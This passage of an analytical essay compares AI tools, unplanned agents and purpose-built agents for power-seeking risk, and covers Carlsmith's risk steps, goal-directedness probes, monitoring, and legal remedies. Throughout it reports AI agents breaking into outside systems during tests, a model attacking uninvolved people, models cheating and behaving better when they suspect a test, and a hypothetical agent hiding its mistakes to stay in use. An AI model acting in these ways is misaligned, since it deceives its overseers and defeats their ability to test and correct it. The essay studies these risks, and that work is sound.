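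One problem with the draw is that it values similar futures independently. If two futures differ only in that the agent has an extra £1,000 in one of them, a randomly drawn goal is as likely to favour the poorer future as the richer one. A real purchasing agent would judge millions of futures by one rule, such as how full the shelves are. By that rule, having an extra £1,000 is often better and hardly ever worse.

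Corin Katzke, of the research group Convergence Analysis, adds that developers train AI systems on human writing and try to give them goals that people have. Money and status help with many human goals, and few people have a goal like pressing a button that changes what they want. Agents that learn their goals from people may therefore seek power more often than agents with random goals.

But they might also learn our restraint. Most people want more money but never try to take over a country. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne make a similar point about states, which can seek power without destroying every rival, partly because they may care at least a little about people in other countries. This is only partly reassuring, since states and people also hold back because others could punish them, and Carlsmith warns against relying on that kind of restraint in AI systems much more powerful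 than we are.

An agent may also fail to work out what would help it achieve its goal. Carlsmith later distinguished "clean" agents, which have a goal and a separate ability to pursue it, from "messy" ones, whose behaviour comes from a mix of habits and impulses. A messy purchasing agent might be very good at negotiating with wholesalers but never consider disabling its off switch. Katzke suggests that such an agent could become cleaner if it noticed that its inconsistency was losing it orders. To do so, it would need to be able to examine and change its own reasoning.

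Gallow's analysis is a good reason not to treat power-seeking as logically inevitable. Experiments are needed to find out how often trained systems seek power, which may vary with the task. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face sought power for a single assignment, so their behavior is only weak evidence of a lasting drive to gain control.

### Carlsmith's six steps

In 2021, Carlsmith considered whether some of the AI systems that companies are likely to build and sell will permanently take power from humanity by 2070. His argument has six steps, and he estimated the probability of each, assuming the earlier ones hold. The argument doesn't depend on most possible goals being dangerous.

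| Step | Estimate |
|---|---|
| 1. People can affordably build AI systems that make plans, understand power, and outperform the best humans at tasks that confer it | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| 3. Systems that would never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would but still look attractive to use | 40% |
| 4. Some systems in use seek power and together cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
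| 5. The problem grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
| 6. This loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

Multiplying the six gives 5.1%.

The third step is uncertain because developers choose systems by behaviour they can measure and don't directly control what the systems aim at. But Carlsmith expects ordinary tests to reveal many problems, and he thinks training hard against visible power-seeking might help a lot.

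The damage in the fourth step equals about six Hurricane Katrinas. That is a disaster, but it is far from the end of human control. People would respond, and might recall products, pass laws or ban some systems. Carlsmith points out that ethical objections have kept people from cloning humans. These responses could fail if AI improves too quickly, or if an agent with long-term plans behaves well for years and seeks power only once people can no longer stop it.

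The choice between tools and agents affects the second step. If Drexler is right that bounded services can do the work, the incentive to build agents may be weak. Lowering the second step's probability from 80% to 20% and keeping the other estimates the same reduces the total from 5.1% to 1.3%. Raising it to 100% increases the total only to 6.4%, because Carlsmith already expected people to want agents.

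The 1.3% is a minimum, since somebody could build a dangerous agent out of curiosity or deploy one by mistake. The steps also affect one another. If companies had little to gain from agents, fewer would find a risky one attractive, so the third step would be less likely too.

Companies have now built agents on purpose, so the second step looks much more likely to be true than it did in 2021. If we also treat the first step as settled, multiplying the last four estimates gives about 10%.

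Carlsmith raised his total to more than 10% in May 2022, without publishing new estimates for the steps. His original figure was also imprecise. When he tried low and high values for every step, the total ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood.

Some later estimates are higher. FOX LA's *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'* reports that in September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade above 10%. This is a stronger claim than Carlsmith's, which covered humanity losing power by 2070, even without extinction.

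Both estimates come from people who chose to work on the problem. Carlsmith moved to Anthropic in late 2025 to help design Claude's character. In 2021 he had warned that most of the people he discussed these questions with were already worried about AI, and that this probably distorted his judgement.

Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) says that no scientific method can determine the odds of AI doing so. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and found many bold claims with little support, speculative calculations, and descriptions that made AI seem human. They would rather study how companies and institutions actually use AI, since any future catastrophe would have to start from those uses.

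This criticism weakens Carlsmith's individual steps less than his overall 5% estimate. A reader who rejects the 5% can say which step is wrong and what evidence would change its probability, such as signs that companies detect power-seeking before they release a system.

The total also leaves out most harm from tools. Carlsmith counted only catastrophes that centre on misaligned systems seeking power, which excludes cases in which AI gives too much power to the wrong people. *Non-loss of control AGI-related catastrophes are out of control too* estimates the chance of an existential catastrophe related to advanced AI at about 12%, and attributes half of it to cases in which people never lose control of the AI. Some of those cases could involve obedient agents rather than tools, but a total that covers only disobedient AI may still leave out about half the risk.

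### Katzke's grid

Katzke reduces the six steps to two questions. Will advanced AI be an agent by default, meaning unless somebody takes care to avoid it? Will such an agent seek power by default? The possible answers give four situations, each with its own strategy.

| | Agents seek power by default | Agents don't seek power by default |
|---|---|---|
| **Advanced AI is an agent by default** | Don't build advanced AI | Treat AI systems as collaborators |
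| **Advanced AI isn't an agent by default** | Build advanced AI, but not agents | Use AI systems as tools |

If both answers are yes, catastrophe is what happens when nobody intervenes, so Katzke's advice is not to build AI this advanced.

If advanced AI can easily remain a tool but agents would seek power, people can safely use the tools as long as nobody builds an agent. A single reckless developer could cause a disaster by building one, so Katzke would use the tools to develop defences as fast as possible.

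Agents that don't seek power could become something like colleagues. Dangers other than power-seeking would then matter more, and people might have to decide whether they owe these agents moral concern. If advanced AI is neither an agent nor power-seeking by default, the main worry is how people use it as a tool.

The grid is useful because it shows that evidence about agency and evidence about power-seeking call for different responses. But agency and power-seeking are matters of degree, and systems in use at the same time can belong in different boxes. A hospital, for example, might use both a harmless forecasting tool and a purchasing agent that hides its mistakes to stay in use.

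The grid also doesn't separate planned agents from unplanned ones. Advanced AI could be an agent by default because every company wants to sell agents, or because training produces them whatever the company wants. Carlsmith's second step also mixes the two, since it gives some weight to planning that emerges whether or not anyone wants it. The difference matters because the advice not to build agents helps only people who know when they are building one. The supplier of the hospital's forecaster would have agreed with that advice and still sold the forecaster, because it didn't realize the forecaster was an agent.

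### What experts thought in 2022

An older survey comes close to comparing planned and unplanned goals. In 2022, Kilian and colleagues, at the National Intelligence University in the United States, asked people at AI companies, universities and organisations concerned with AI risk to rate 47 possible developments. They received 79 sets of ratings for likelihood but only 42 for effect on society and security, perhaps because many respondents found the questions about effect too speculative. Some of the average ratings, out of 100, are below.

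| Development | Likelihood | Impact |
|---|---|---|
| A network of interacting AI systems, similar to Drexler's services | 66 | 32 |
| AI as capable as people in every field | 51 | 74 |
| AI systems that gather resources and influence | 65 | 84 |
| AI systems that misread or harmfully pursue the goals people set | 74 | 70 |
| Trained models with hidden goals of their own | 57 | 56 |

The respondents thought a network of services was more likely than a single human-level system, but much less disruptive. They rated influence-seeking among the most serious developments, close behind an AI arms race and a sudden leap in AI's abilities. They also considered failures to follow the goals people set more likely and more harmful than hidden goals, so their ratings don't support the idea that unplanned goals are worse.

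That last comparison deserves little weight. Kilian and colleagues recruited some respondents through online forums and conferences on AI risk, and let them describe their own expertise. The likelihood ratings also aren't probabilities, since the ratings for when advanced AI would arrive add up to 151 (42 for under 20 years, 66 for 20 to 40 years, and 43 for later). Respondents answered before companies sold agents that could work alone for hours, so they had little experience of either kind of failure.

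### Planned and unplanned agents compared

The hospital allows a more direct comparison, between its purchasing agent and the forecaster that caused shortages while everyone believed it was a tool.

| | Unplanned agent: the forecaster | Built agent: the purchasing system |
|---|---|---|
| Is anyone watching what it does? | Staff check its accuracy, which looks excellent | Managers log its orders and cap its spending |
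| Is its goal written down? | No | Yes, but training may have added others |
| What access does it have? | Only the pharmacists who follow its numbers | An account, suppliers' websites and email |
| Who is responsible? | Supplier, managers and pharmacists can each blame the others | The managers chose its goal and gave it the account |

People watch a built agent because they know it acts. Carlsmith's more hopeful estimates depend on this, since he expects developers to test for power-seeking and look out for systems that hide it. Nobody has the same reason to examine a forecaster. The hospital might check only how accurate the forecasts are, and find them more accurate each month.

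People can compare an agent's behaviour with a written goal. If the purchasing agent fills a corridor with paper towels, a manager can see that this isn't what "keep drugs in stock" meant. But when the forecaster predicts 200 vials and the wards use 200, nothing seems wrong. The written goal helps less if the agent has learned to satisfy whoever grades it, because it may follow the instructions only while it expects somebody to check.

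The built agent is usually more dangerous than the forecaster because of its access. It can quickly place a hundred orders itself, whereas the forecaster can do nothing unless people act on its advice. But a forecaster whose advice a thousand hospitals follow has more effect on the supply of antibiotics than an agent with one hospital's bank account.

Responsibility matters in practice because somebody has to look for the fault. When the purchasing agent overspends, the managers know they set its goal, so they can start by checking that. After a shortage, the supplier can point to the forecaster's accuracy, the pharmacists can say they followed the forecast, and the managers can say they only bought a tool. They may all be right, and the shortages may continue while they argue.

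An unplanned agent can do more harm than a built one because it may run for much longer before anyone notices the problem. Suppose the forecaster costs the hospital £2,000 a week in emergency deliveries and nobody works out why for two years. The total is £208,000. If the purchasing agent wastes £50,000 a day but an alarm stops it after two days, the total is £100,000, about half as much. If the alarm took five days, the built agent would have done more damage, at £250,000.

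Carlsmith's estimates can illustrate the same trade-off for catastrophes. His third, fourth and fifth steps multiply to 10.4%. Suppose that with nobody watching, the fourth step rises from 65% to 90% for unplanned agents, but their narrow access cuts the fifth from 40% to 20%. The product falls to 7.2%. If unplanned agents had access as wide as planned ones, the fifth step would stay at 40% and the product would rise to 14.4%. The 90% and 20% are invented, but the example shows that which kind is more dangerous depends on how far an unnoticed agent can reach, not only on whether somebody planned it.

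Unplanned agents are more dangerous than planned ones when both have similar access. If two forecasting systems have the same influence on hospitals, the one whose effects nobody suspects is more dangerous. But this isn't true as a general rule, because people tend to give the systems they build as agents much more access than the ones they regard as tools.

Agents built on purpose can also acquire unplanned goals, as OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents did when they broke into other organisations' computers. The advantages of planning can then disappear. The managers may still keep a log, but an agent that has learned to please its grader could leave its mistakes out of its reports. It would still have the access it was given to do its job, and the harm could continue until someone noticed. If a purchasing agent wasted £50,000 a day and concealed it for 100 days, the hospital would lose £5 million,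 24 times what the forecaster cost.

The comparison changes again once the hospital discovers the problem. When it understands what its forecaster is doing, the pharmacists can ignore the next forecast and order 330 vials. But the hospital will find it harder to stop relying on a purchasing agent with a hidden goal if the staff who used to place the orders have left.

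## How hard is each scenario to make safe?

People can correct a harmful AI system only if they know what it is doing, and each scenario makes that hard for a different reason. The maker of a tool has to show that a capable model has no goals and that the software around it stays within its intended limits. The main difficulty with an unplanned agent is noticing that it exists. Anyone who builds an agent on purpose has to give it the right goals and confirm that it keeps them when nobody is checking. A purchasing agent that relies on a forecasting model with a hidden goal poses all these problems at once.

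### Showing that a tool is only a tool

A supplier that finds a goal in its model knows the model isn't a tool, but it learns much less from finding nothing. If a forecasting model steers events in one situation out of 10,000, a supplier that tests it in 1,000 random situations has a 90% chance of seeing nothing wrong, because 0.9999^1,000 is about 0.90. To be 95% sure that such situations are rarer than one in a million, the supplier would need about three million tests without a failure. The tests would also have to resemble real use, which tests on old records don't. Bengio and colleagues base their bound for Scientist AI on the training process instead of on tests, but nobody can yet calculate the numbers in it.

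The scaffold is easier to check, because people can read its code and list every action it allows. But the supplier has to check the whole product, and repeat the check whenever an engineer adds a function or connects the product to something new.

Even careful developers get these boundaries wrong. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four security tests in which Claude models gained access to other organisations' systems. The instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected the models to the open internet. A tool with the same connection would have done less with it than these agents did, but the error was in ordinary software, which is supposed to be the easy part to make safe.

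### Noticing an agent that nobody planned

Anthropic's search for those incidents shows how easily investigators can miss something even when they know what to look for. Its first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. In August, while preparing records for METR, Anthropic came across a set of transcripts it had missed, in which the model also had internet access. They contained a fourth incident, from January.

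Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million (about 2%) for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude reviewed those. It found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. This is fairly reassuring, although a reviewer from the same family as the models under review may miss the same problems they do.

Nobody would know what to search for in the hospital forecaster's record, because it would contain only a series of accurate forecasts, whereas a break-in leaves web addresses. It would be more practical for suppliers to look for products whose circumstances could produce such an agent. They could ask whether a product's answers can change the results used to judge it, and whether anyone chooses between versions based on those results.

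If both answers are yes, as they are for the antibiotic forecaster, the supplier could run a trial. It could pick half of its hospitals at random and add 20 vials to every forecast they receive. If those hospitals' use rose from 200 vials to 220, the forecasts would be influencing it. To show that the forecaster exploits this influence, the hospitals would also need a measure that low orders can't improve, such as the number of prescriptions pharmacists couldn't fill.

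Such a trial can detect only goals that depend on a feedback loop somebody has thought of. A model that picked up a goal from human writing, or developed a planner during training, might not need such a loop. To find those goals, researchers have to examine the model's behaviour or its internal activity.

### Measuring goal-directedness

The simplest measure of goal-directedness is success at the task, but success depends on both ability and effort. Everitt and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separate the two by measuring how fully a model uses its abilities towards the goal it was given.

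Suppose two purchasing models compare wholesalers for the hospital. Tests of separate skills, such as reading price lists and adding delivery costs, show that the first could save £1,000 a month, but it saves only £600 because it stops after checking three wholesalers. The second is worse at arithmetic and could save at most £500, but it saves all of that. The second model is therefore more goal-directed, even though the first is more successful.

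In April 2025, Everitt and colleagues tested leading models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI and found that most were not fully goal-directed, but models could not yet work alone for days. The measure also covers only the goal that the testers assigned, so a model with a low score might be careless or might be saving its effort for something else.

A high success rate also doesn't show which goal a system is pursuing. An agent could be trying to keep shelves full, win its grader's approval or stay in use. With any of these goals, it will place the right orders while people are watching, so those orders don't change how likely each goal is relative to the others.

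### What the maze experiment found

In the maze experiment published in February 2026, Arghal and colleagues tested GPT-OSS-20B on five grid sizes, from 7 by 7 squares to 15 by 15, and six wall densities, from an open floor to a maze with only one route between any two points. They generated ten grids for each combination, 300 in all, and the model tried each grid ten times. An attempt failed if it took more than 1.5 times as many moves as the shortest route to the target.

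The share of the model's moves that were the best available fell from 97% on the smallest grids to 79% on the largest, and from 100% on open floors to 67% in the densest mazes. The assigned goal was the same throughout, so these declines mostly show that the task got harder.

Some grids had a locked door between the model and the target. The model fetched the key and reached the target every time, so it could handle a task with an intermediate step. In grids with a key but no door, the model was often drawn towards the useless key, but the success rate alone didn't show this because the model still reached the target in 99% of runs.

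The researchers also made grids with two equally short routes, one of which had a useless key on it. The model picked up the key in 67% of runs, whereas a model indifferent to it would have done so in about half. They suggest that the model had learned from games that keys mean progress, and that this association competed with its instructions. Its success rate was 71% with the key and 76% in matching grids without one, but with only 100 pairs of runs, the gap could easily be due to chance.

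Failure can also mislead, because a model may pursue the right goal with a wrong picture of its surroundings. Probes reconstructed the map from the model's internal activity. The best one identified 70 to 76% of the squares and, on average, placed the model and the target less than two squares from their true positions. It located the walls much less precisely.

On average, 58% of the moves that were wrong in the real grid were right on the reconstructed map. Arghal and colleagues infer that many failures came from an imprecise map rather than a lack of purpose. But one or two of the four directions usually count as right, so perhaps a quarter to a half of the errors would be right on an unrelated map by chance. Overall, the model's moves also fitted the real grid better than the reconstructed one (about 87% against 82.5%), so the probe had missed some of the information the model was using.

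A different probe was used to predict the model's next moves. After the model had reasoned about the grid, the probe predicted the first move correctly 66% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. It did best at predicting five moves in a row when it used activity from before the reasoning, getting all five right in 7.3% of cases. Random guessing would get all five right 0.1% of the time, but this would rise to 3% if the guesses were limited to two directions because the target was known to be above and to the right. The results are therefore good evidence that the model plans one move ahead, but only modest evidence that it plans further.

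During reasoning, the map became harder to read, with accuracy falling from 75% to 60%, while the next move became easier to read. A monitor that tried to detect goals this way only at the end of the reasoning could therefore pick up what the model was about to do but miss much of the information about where it was heading.

The experiment also didn't show that the model relies on the information the probes found. In preliminary tests, the researchers edited the model's internal activity as if the target or the model were on a different square, but its moves changed only when they edited every layer at once. They studied one fairly small model on one toy task with the whole grid in view, whereas a hospital's purchasing agent never sees the whole market. They chose the full view partly because language models, including the most advanced ones, did poorly when they could see only part of the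 grid.

### Confirming a built agent's goals

With a built agent, the developers at least know which goal they intended. But the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) explains that confirming that the agent has that goal is harder than testing its abilities, because the test has to show what the agent will do when it gets the opportunity, not just what it can do. Similarly, a hospital can more easily find out whether a pharmacist can open the drugs cabinet than whether they would steal from it.

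Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) shows how much a developer has to argue to call such a system safe. Anthropic has to show that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that the misalignment it knows about will do little harm, and that serious misalignment it doesn't know about is very unlikely. It supports the last claim with four lines of evidence, including its experience with earlier models and the results of its alignment tests. It considers two of the four strong enough to make such misalignment only "somewhat unlikely".

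Several moderate pieces of evidence can add up to a strong case only if they don't all fail for the same reason, and here they could. If models recognise tests and behave better in them, the test results become less reliable, and so does any experience with earlier models that came from similar tests. Anthropic lists among the limits of its assessment that models may recognise tests more often than it believes. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its September models raised the estimated risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from very low to low, because the break-ins had made the company less certain.

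Unsafe conduct in Anthropic's tests fell sharply between Claude Mythos 5 and its successor, Mythos 5.2, according to Pogorelec's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). But AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 often considered the possibility that it was being tested.

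The AISI finding makes the improvement much harder to interpret. A model might misbehave in 1% of cases when it suspects a test and in 30% when it doesn't. If it suspects a test in 90% of test runs, it will misbehave in 3.9% of them (0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 30%). If it suspects a test in only 10% of real work, it will misbehave in about 27% of cases there (0.1 × 1% + 0.9 × 30%). A well-trained model that misbehaved in 3.9% of cases everywhere would get the same test result.

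XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI already disagreed in October about which explanation fitted the models after Mythos 5. A small experiment suggests that both may be partly right. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), peralice gave Claude Fable 5.2, the same model as Mythos 5.2 with stricter safeguards, a task designed to tempt it to cheat. It cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the instructions began with a line saying the task measured behaviour. The same line barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it.

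Fable 5.2 is sensitive to being tested, but it cheated less than Fable 5.1 even when nobody mentioned a test. Some of the improvement may be real, unless the model had recognised the trap in many of those runs. peralice calls the results very tentative because the work took only a couple of days and compared the models on a single task.

In 43% of the transcripts from Anthropic's automated audit of Mythos 5.2, reviewers found internal signs that the model was treating the situation as a test and linked them to a choice it made. The figure for Mythos 5.1 was 35%. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that the company hardly estimates whether this awareness made the choices better or worse, or by how much. The objection is fair, because without that estimate nobody can correct the test results for the effect of the awareness.

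Models may also recognize tests most often in the scenarios where developers most need to know what a model would really do. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* notes that an earlier model, Mythos Preview, considered that it might be under test in about 29% of transcripts, and more often in scenarios about resisting shutdown or working with great autonomy.

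Bad behaviour in a test is informative even if the model thinks the situation isn't real. In July 2026, during a security test at AISI, Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with its task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the situation in simulations (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). The model often reasoned that its targets were simulated, but its justifications were invalid. It also frequently attacked in cases where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. Developers therefore shouldn't excuse misconduct on the grounds that the model believed it was in a simulation, or be much reassured by good conduct when the model suspected a test.

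Developers can also monitor agents while they work. Often a second model reads an agent's actions and written reasoning, and blocks anything that looks harmful. Monitoring can work without the developer knowing the agent's goals in advance, but only if the agent's behaviour reveals them in time. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found that many of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

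### When many developers have to hold back

If developers can't confirm an agent's goals, they could decide not to build it. But one developer's restraint protects people only if the others hold back too. If each of 20 developers independently had a 5% chance of building a dangerous agent in a given year, the chance that at least one would do so would be 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%.

| Number of developers | Chance of at least one dangerous agent in a year | Chance within five years |
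|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 23% |
| 5 | 23% | 72% |
| 10 | 40% | 92% |
| 20 | 64% | 99% |

The 5% is invented, but the pattern doesn't depend on it. Cutting the number of developers from 20 to five reduces the combined yearly risk by about two thirds. For all 20 to have a combined yearly risk of 5%, each one's risk would have to be about a twentieth as high, or roughly one in 390.

Real developers don't decide independently, because they read the same research, use similar training methods and watch one another's products. In the extreme case where they all make the same choice, the chance of at least one dangerous agent is 5%, the same as for a single developer.

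A less extreme case is more realistic. In nine years out of ten, each developer has only a 1% chance of building a dangerous agent. In the tenth year, a new technique makes such agents cheap to build and tempting, and the chance rises to 41%. Each developer's average is still 5%, but the chance of at least one dangerous agent in a year falls from 64% to 0.9 × 18% + 0.1 × 100%, or about 26%. But in a bad year, about eight of the 20 developers would build one, and defenders would have to deal with all of them at once.

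With competition, though, one developer's launch can push its rivals to follow. If each developer still has a 5% chance of launching a dangerous agent unprompted, the chance of at least one remains 64%. Rivals react only after the first launch, so their reactions can only add to the number of agents.

These figures cover accidents as well as decisions. A supplier that doesn't know its forecaster is an agent can't choose to hold back, so its share of the 5% falls only if it gets better at detecting agents. The figures give the chance that a dangerous agent exists. The chance of a disaster also depends on how well people can contain it.

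### Would better tools help the first agent or its opponents?

Some people who worry about AI risk argue that developing powerful tools first could make later agents more dangerous. They had hoped that early agents would be poor at planning and at understanding the world, so people could learn from their clumsy attempts to gain influence. But if excellent planning and forecasting tools already exist, the first agent with a goal can use them. This is called a *planning overhang*, by analogy with a hardware overhang, in which powerful computers accumulate before anyone writes software that can exploit them.

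On this argument, even improvements that help everyone can favour the agent. People can already plan, so a tool that plans at human level gives them little, but an agent that was otherwise bad at planning would gain a lot from it. One possible conclusion is that developers should speed up work on agents and slow down work on tools, so that the first agents arrive while the available planning tools are still weak.

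So far, AI development has not followed this pattern. Developers turned language models into agents almost as soon as the models could do useful work, and the same model usually does both the planning and the acting. The time horizons that METR measures grew over several years, so people could study many weak agents before strong ones arrived. Deliberately speeding up agents would also certainly bring their dangers sooner, to avoid an overhang that may never form.

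The argument is stronger if developers succeed in holding back from building agents. If they all built only tools for ten years while the tools improved, the first developer to change course could add a scaffold to one and have an agent that benefits from ten years of improvements in planning. Restraint would then make a dangerous agent less likely in any one year but more capable if someone eventually built it.

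The opposing argument is that people can use the same ten years, and the same tools, to strengthen their defences. Mozilla has used successive Claude models this year to find and fix security faults in its Firefox web browser. Pogorelec quotes a Mozilla engineer as saying that each round left fewer and subtler bugs. A future agent would therefore have fewer ways to break into Firefox.

But the same engineer said that Mythos 5.2 had found roughly twice as many bugs as Mythos 5.1, and a security firm reported that one in six of the bugs Mythos found had been missed by every other leading model the firm tried. Many bugs had therefore survived the earlier rounds, and anyone who got the newer model before Mozilla could have found them first.

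How much the defenders gain depends on whether both sides find the same faults. If a program has 100 faults and a tool finds 90 of them, the defenders can fix those, leaving ten. An attacker whose copy of the tool finds the same 90 gains nothing. If the attacker's copy instead has an independent 90% chance of finding each remaining fault, it will find about nine, and one may be enough to break in.

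The defence argument works unusually well for software, because a supplier can fix a fault once and send the fix to everyone. There is no such fix for a manager who believes a persuasive email, or for a hospital whose staff have forgotten how to order drugs. Planning tools would also help an agent exploit these weaknesses, which defenders would need years of training and reorganisation to remove. So the overhang is most worrying for plans that work through people, and least worrying for attacks on software that defenders have already searched for faults with the same tools.

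## What should laws and institutions do in each scenario?

When an AI system leaves a hospital without insulin, who could most easily have prevented it depends on the scenario. People decide what a tool is for and act on its answers, so laws about tools should mainly govern the people who sell and use them. If an agent arises by accident, nobody chose its goal, and only the people who train and test the system are likely to discover that goal. If an agent is built deliberately, the managers who run it chose its goal and gave it a bank account, and they can restrict both.

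### Rules for tools

Much misuse of AI tools is already illegal. A criminal who has a model write fraudulent emails commits the same fraud as one who writes them by hand. Lawmakers mostly need to make such misuse harder, for example by requiring sellers of dangerous biological materials to check their customers.

The main instrument for dealing with honest mistakes is *product liability*, the law on who pays when a product causes harm. Suppose a forecasting tool has a 4% chance each year of causing a shortage that costs hospitals £5 million, and £100,000 of extra testing would cut the chance to 1%. The testing is worth doing because it prevents an average of £150,000 of harm a year, but a supplier would save money by skipping it unless it had to pay for the shortages.

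Liability works only while the supplier can pay for the damage. A company worth £50 million that causes £5 billion of harm can pay 1% of the bill, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it little reason to guard against disasters that large. Liability also can't stop a government from finding its opponents with a tool used exactly as the maker intended.

Checks on concentrated power have to limit the people at the top. A legislature could require a judge's approval for any use of AI to search private messages, and ministries could buy from several developers and let outsiders inspect the models for hidden loyalties. Secrecy makes such checks harder. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), which a group of advocates sent to President Trump in September, asks the White House to publish a voluntary federal framework for reviewing *frontier* models, meaning the most capable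 ones. The letter describes a confidential process that gives the government priority access.

Some measures that keep power from concentrating also make misuse easier. *The future of AI*, a set of scenarios for policymakers from the Centre for Future Generations, treats open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, as one such measure, but says they require strong defences because criminals can download them too.

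### Rules for agents that nobody planned

Since a supplier may not know that its forecaster is an agent, lawmakers have to write rules about how suppliers develop products. They could require anyone who sells forecasts to an essential service to say whether the forecasts can change the results used to judge them. If so, the supplier would have to run a live trial like the one with 20 extra vials.

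Incident reports help because one customer rarely sees enough to recognise a pattern. Suppose a hospital normally has an unexplained antibiotic shortage once in ten years, and a faulty forecaster raises this to once in two. After two years, a typical hospital has had one shortage and blamed bad luck. A regulator that collects reports from 200 hospitals would expect about 40 reports in that time but receive about 200.

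Suppliers and customers can also set a trigger for stopping by agreeing in advance which test result would make them act and what they would do. For example, they might agree to withdraw the forecaster if the wards' use rises by more than 10 vials in the trial. Agreeing in advance matters because by the time the result arrives, the supplier will have sales to protect and the hospital may have no one left to place orders, so both will be tempted to explain the result away.

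Triggers also cause false alarms. If a regulator tests 500 products every month and the test fails 1% of sound products, about five suppliers a month will have to stop for no reason. Most triggers should instead send customers back to an earlier version or to ordering by hand while someone investigates.

### Rules for agents built on purpose

A built agent's owner can limit how much it does unsupervised, what it can do at all, or both. Safin and Balta (2026), in *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*, rate each on a five-level scale. Their autonomy scale runs from an agent that carries out single commands to one that people only monitor. Their agency scale measures what Bengio and colleagues call affordances. At its lowest level, a system can only reason about text that people give it, and at its highest, it can make payments and other changes that are hard to undo.

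Agents should be supervised more closely as they become able to do more. Safin and Balta accept a system that makes irreversible changes if a person triggers each one, and an unsupervised agent that reads new legislation and writes briefings. They see the greatest barriers to an agent that files contracts by itself from start to finish. Under this approach, a hospital's agent could compare wholesalers and draft orders overnight, and a pharmacist would send the orders in the morning.

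They consider the unsupervised reader fairly safe because it can't alter any official record. But the antibiotic forecaster couldn't alter records either, and it still caused shortages because pharmacists trusted it. Limits on access therefore protect people only if those who read the output are able and willing to disagree with it.

Human approval also comes in two forms. A *checkpoint* always stops the agent at a fixed step, while *escalation* lets the agent decide when to ask for help. Escalation takes less of people's time because most orders go through without review, but an agent that has learned to get good ratings from its grader may not report a case that makes it look bad. The law should require checkpoints for insulin and other purchases where a mistake could kill someone.

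Agents should also have to identify themselves and the organisation responsible for them. If a wholesaler receives 1,000 orders for a drug one night and can see that 900 came from copies of the same agent, it can suspect a shared mistake and ration the drug before it runs out. Anyone an agent harms will also know whom to sue.

The hospital that deploys an agent chooses the agent's goal and spending limit, so the hospital should normally pay for harm caused by those choices, and the supplier should pay for harm caused by faults in training. Where nobody can separate the two causes, *joint and several* liability lets the injured party claim the full amount from either the hospital or the supplier, who then divide the cost between themselves. This rule would suit the case of the forecaster, where everyone involved could blame someone else.

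### Banning full autonomy

Some researchers want to forbid the most independent agents. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues at Hugging Face, 2025) grades systems by how much control the model has over what the program does. The hospital examples below are invented.

| Level | What the model decides | Hospital example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing about what the program does next | Summarises a delivery note |
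| 2 | Which branch of the program runs | Sends a query to the pharmacy or to finance |
| 3 | Which function to run, and with what inputs | Looks up a price at a wholesaler it picks |
| 4 | What to do next and whether to continue | Compares suppliers, orders and chases late deliveries |
| 5 | What new code to write and run | Writes and runs its own program for trading surplus drugs |

Mitchell and colleagues argue that nobody should build systems that can write and execute their own code beyond predefined constraints, because such systems could override any controls people had put in place. They prefer semi-autonomous systems, which leave people some control.

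This view comes from asking how rising autonomy affects values such as accuracy, efficiency and safety. An agent that needs less guidance saves more time, but its errors also compound. A false belief can lead it to choose the wrong function, then take a series of wrong actions that end in a result nobody wanted. The analysis draws on research, product marketing and news stories, and it doesn't measure how much risk each level of autonomy adds. It is therefore a good argument for caution at every increase in autonomy, but a weaker one for setting the limit just below the fifth level.

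The definition is also hard to apply. Claude wrote and ran a lot of code when it translated Bun, which would put it on the top level, although a person set the task and decided when to use the result. A purchasing agent with a fixed list of functions and £1 million to spend is one level lower and could quickly do more damage. The words "beyond predefined constraints" might exempt Claude's work, but then the ban depends on whether the constraints hold. In 2026 such constraints failed during tests at Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. Mitchell and colleagues do call their levels only one way to categorise agents, and accept that the risk also depends on the task and on how people are involved.

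### Aguirre's gates

Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the dangers of powerful technology, would forbid systems that are highly autonomous, general and intelligent all at once. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) argues that the worst dangers come from this combination. A self-driving car is autonomous but narrow, and AlphaGo was brilliant but could only play Go, so neither has all three properties. He calls systems that people can control Tool AI, and compares them to a chainsaw, which is dangerous but, unlike a pet tiger, has no will of its own.

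He proposes four measures:

1. Developers measure and report the computation that they use to train and run large models.
2. Governments cap that computation. The caps start at 10^27 arithmetic operations in total for any model and 10^20 operations a second while it runs, which by Aguirre's rough conversion takes about 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips.
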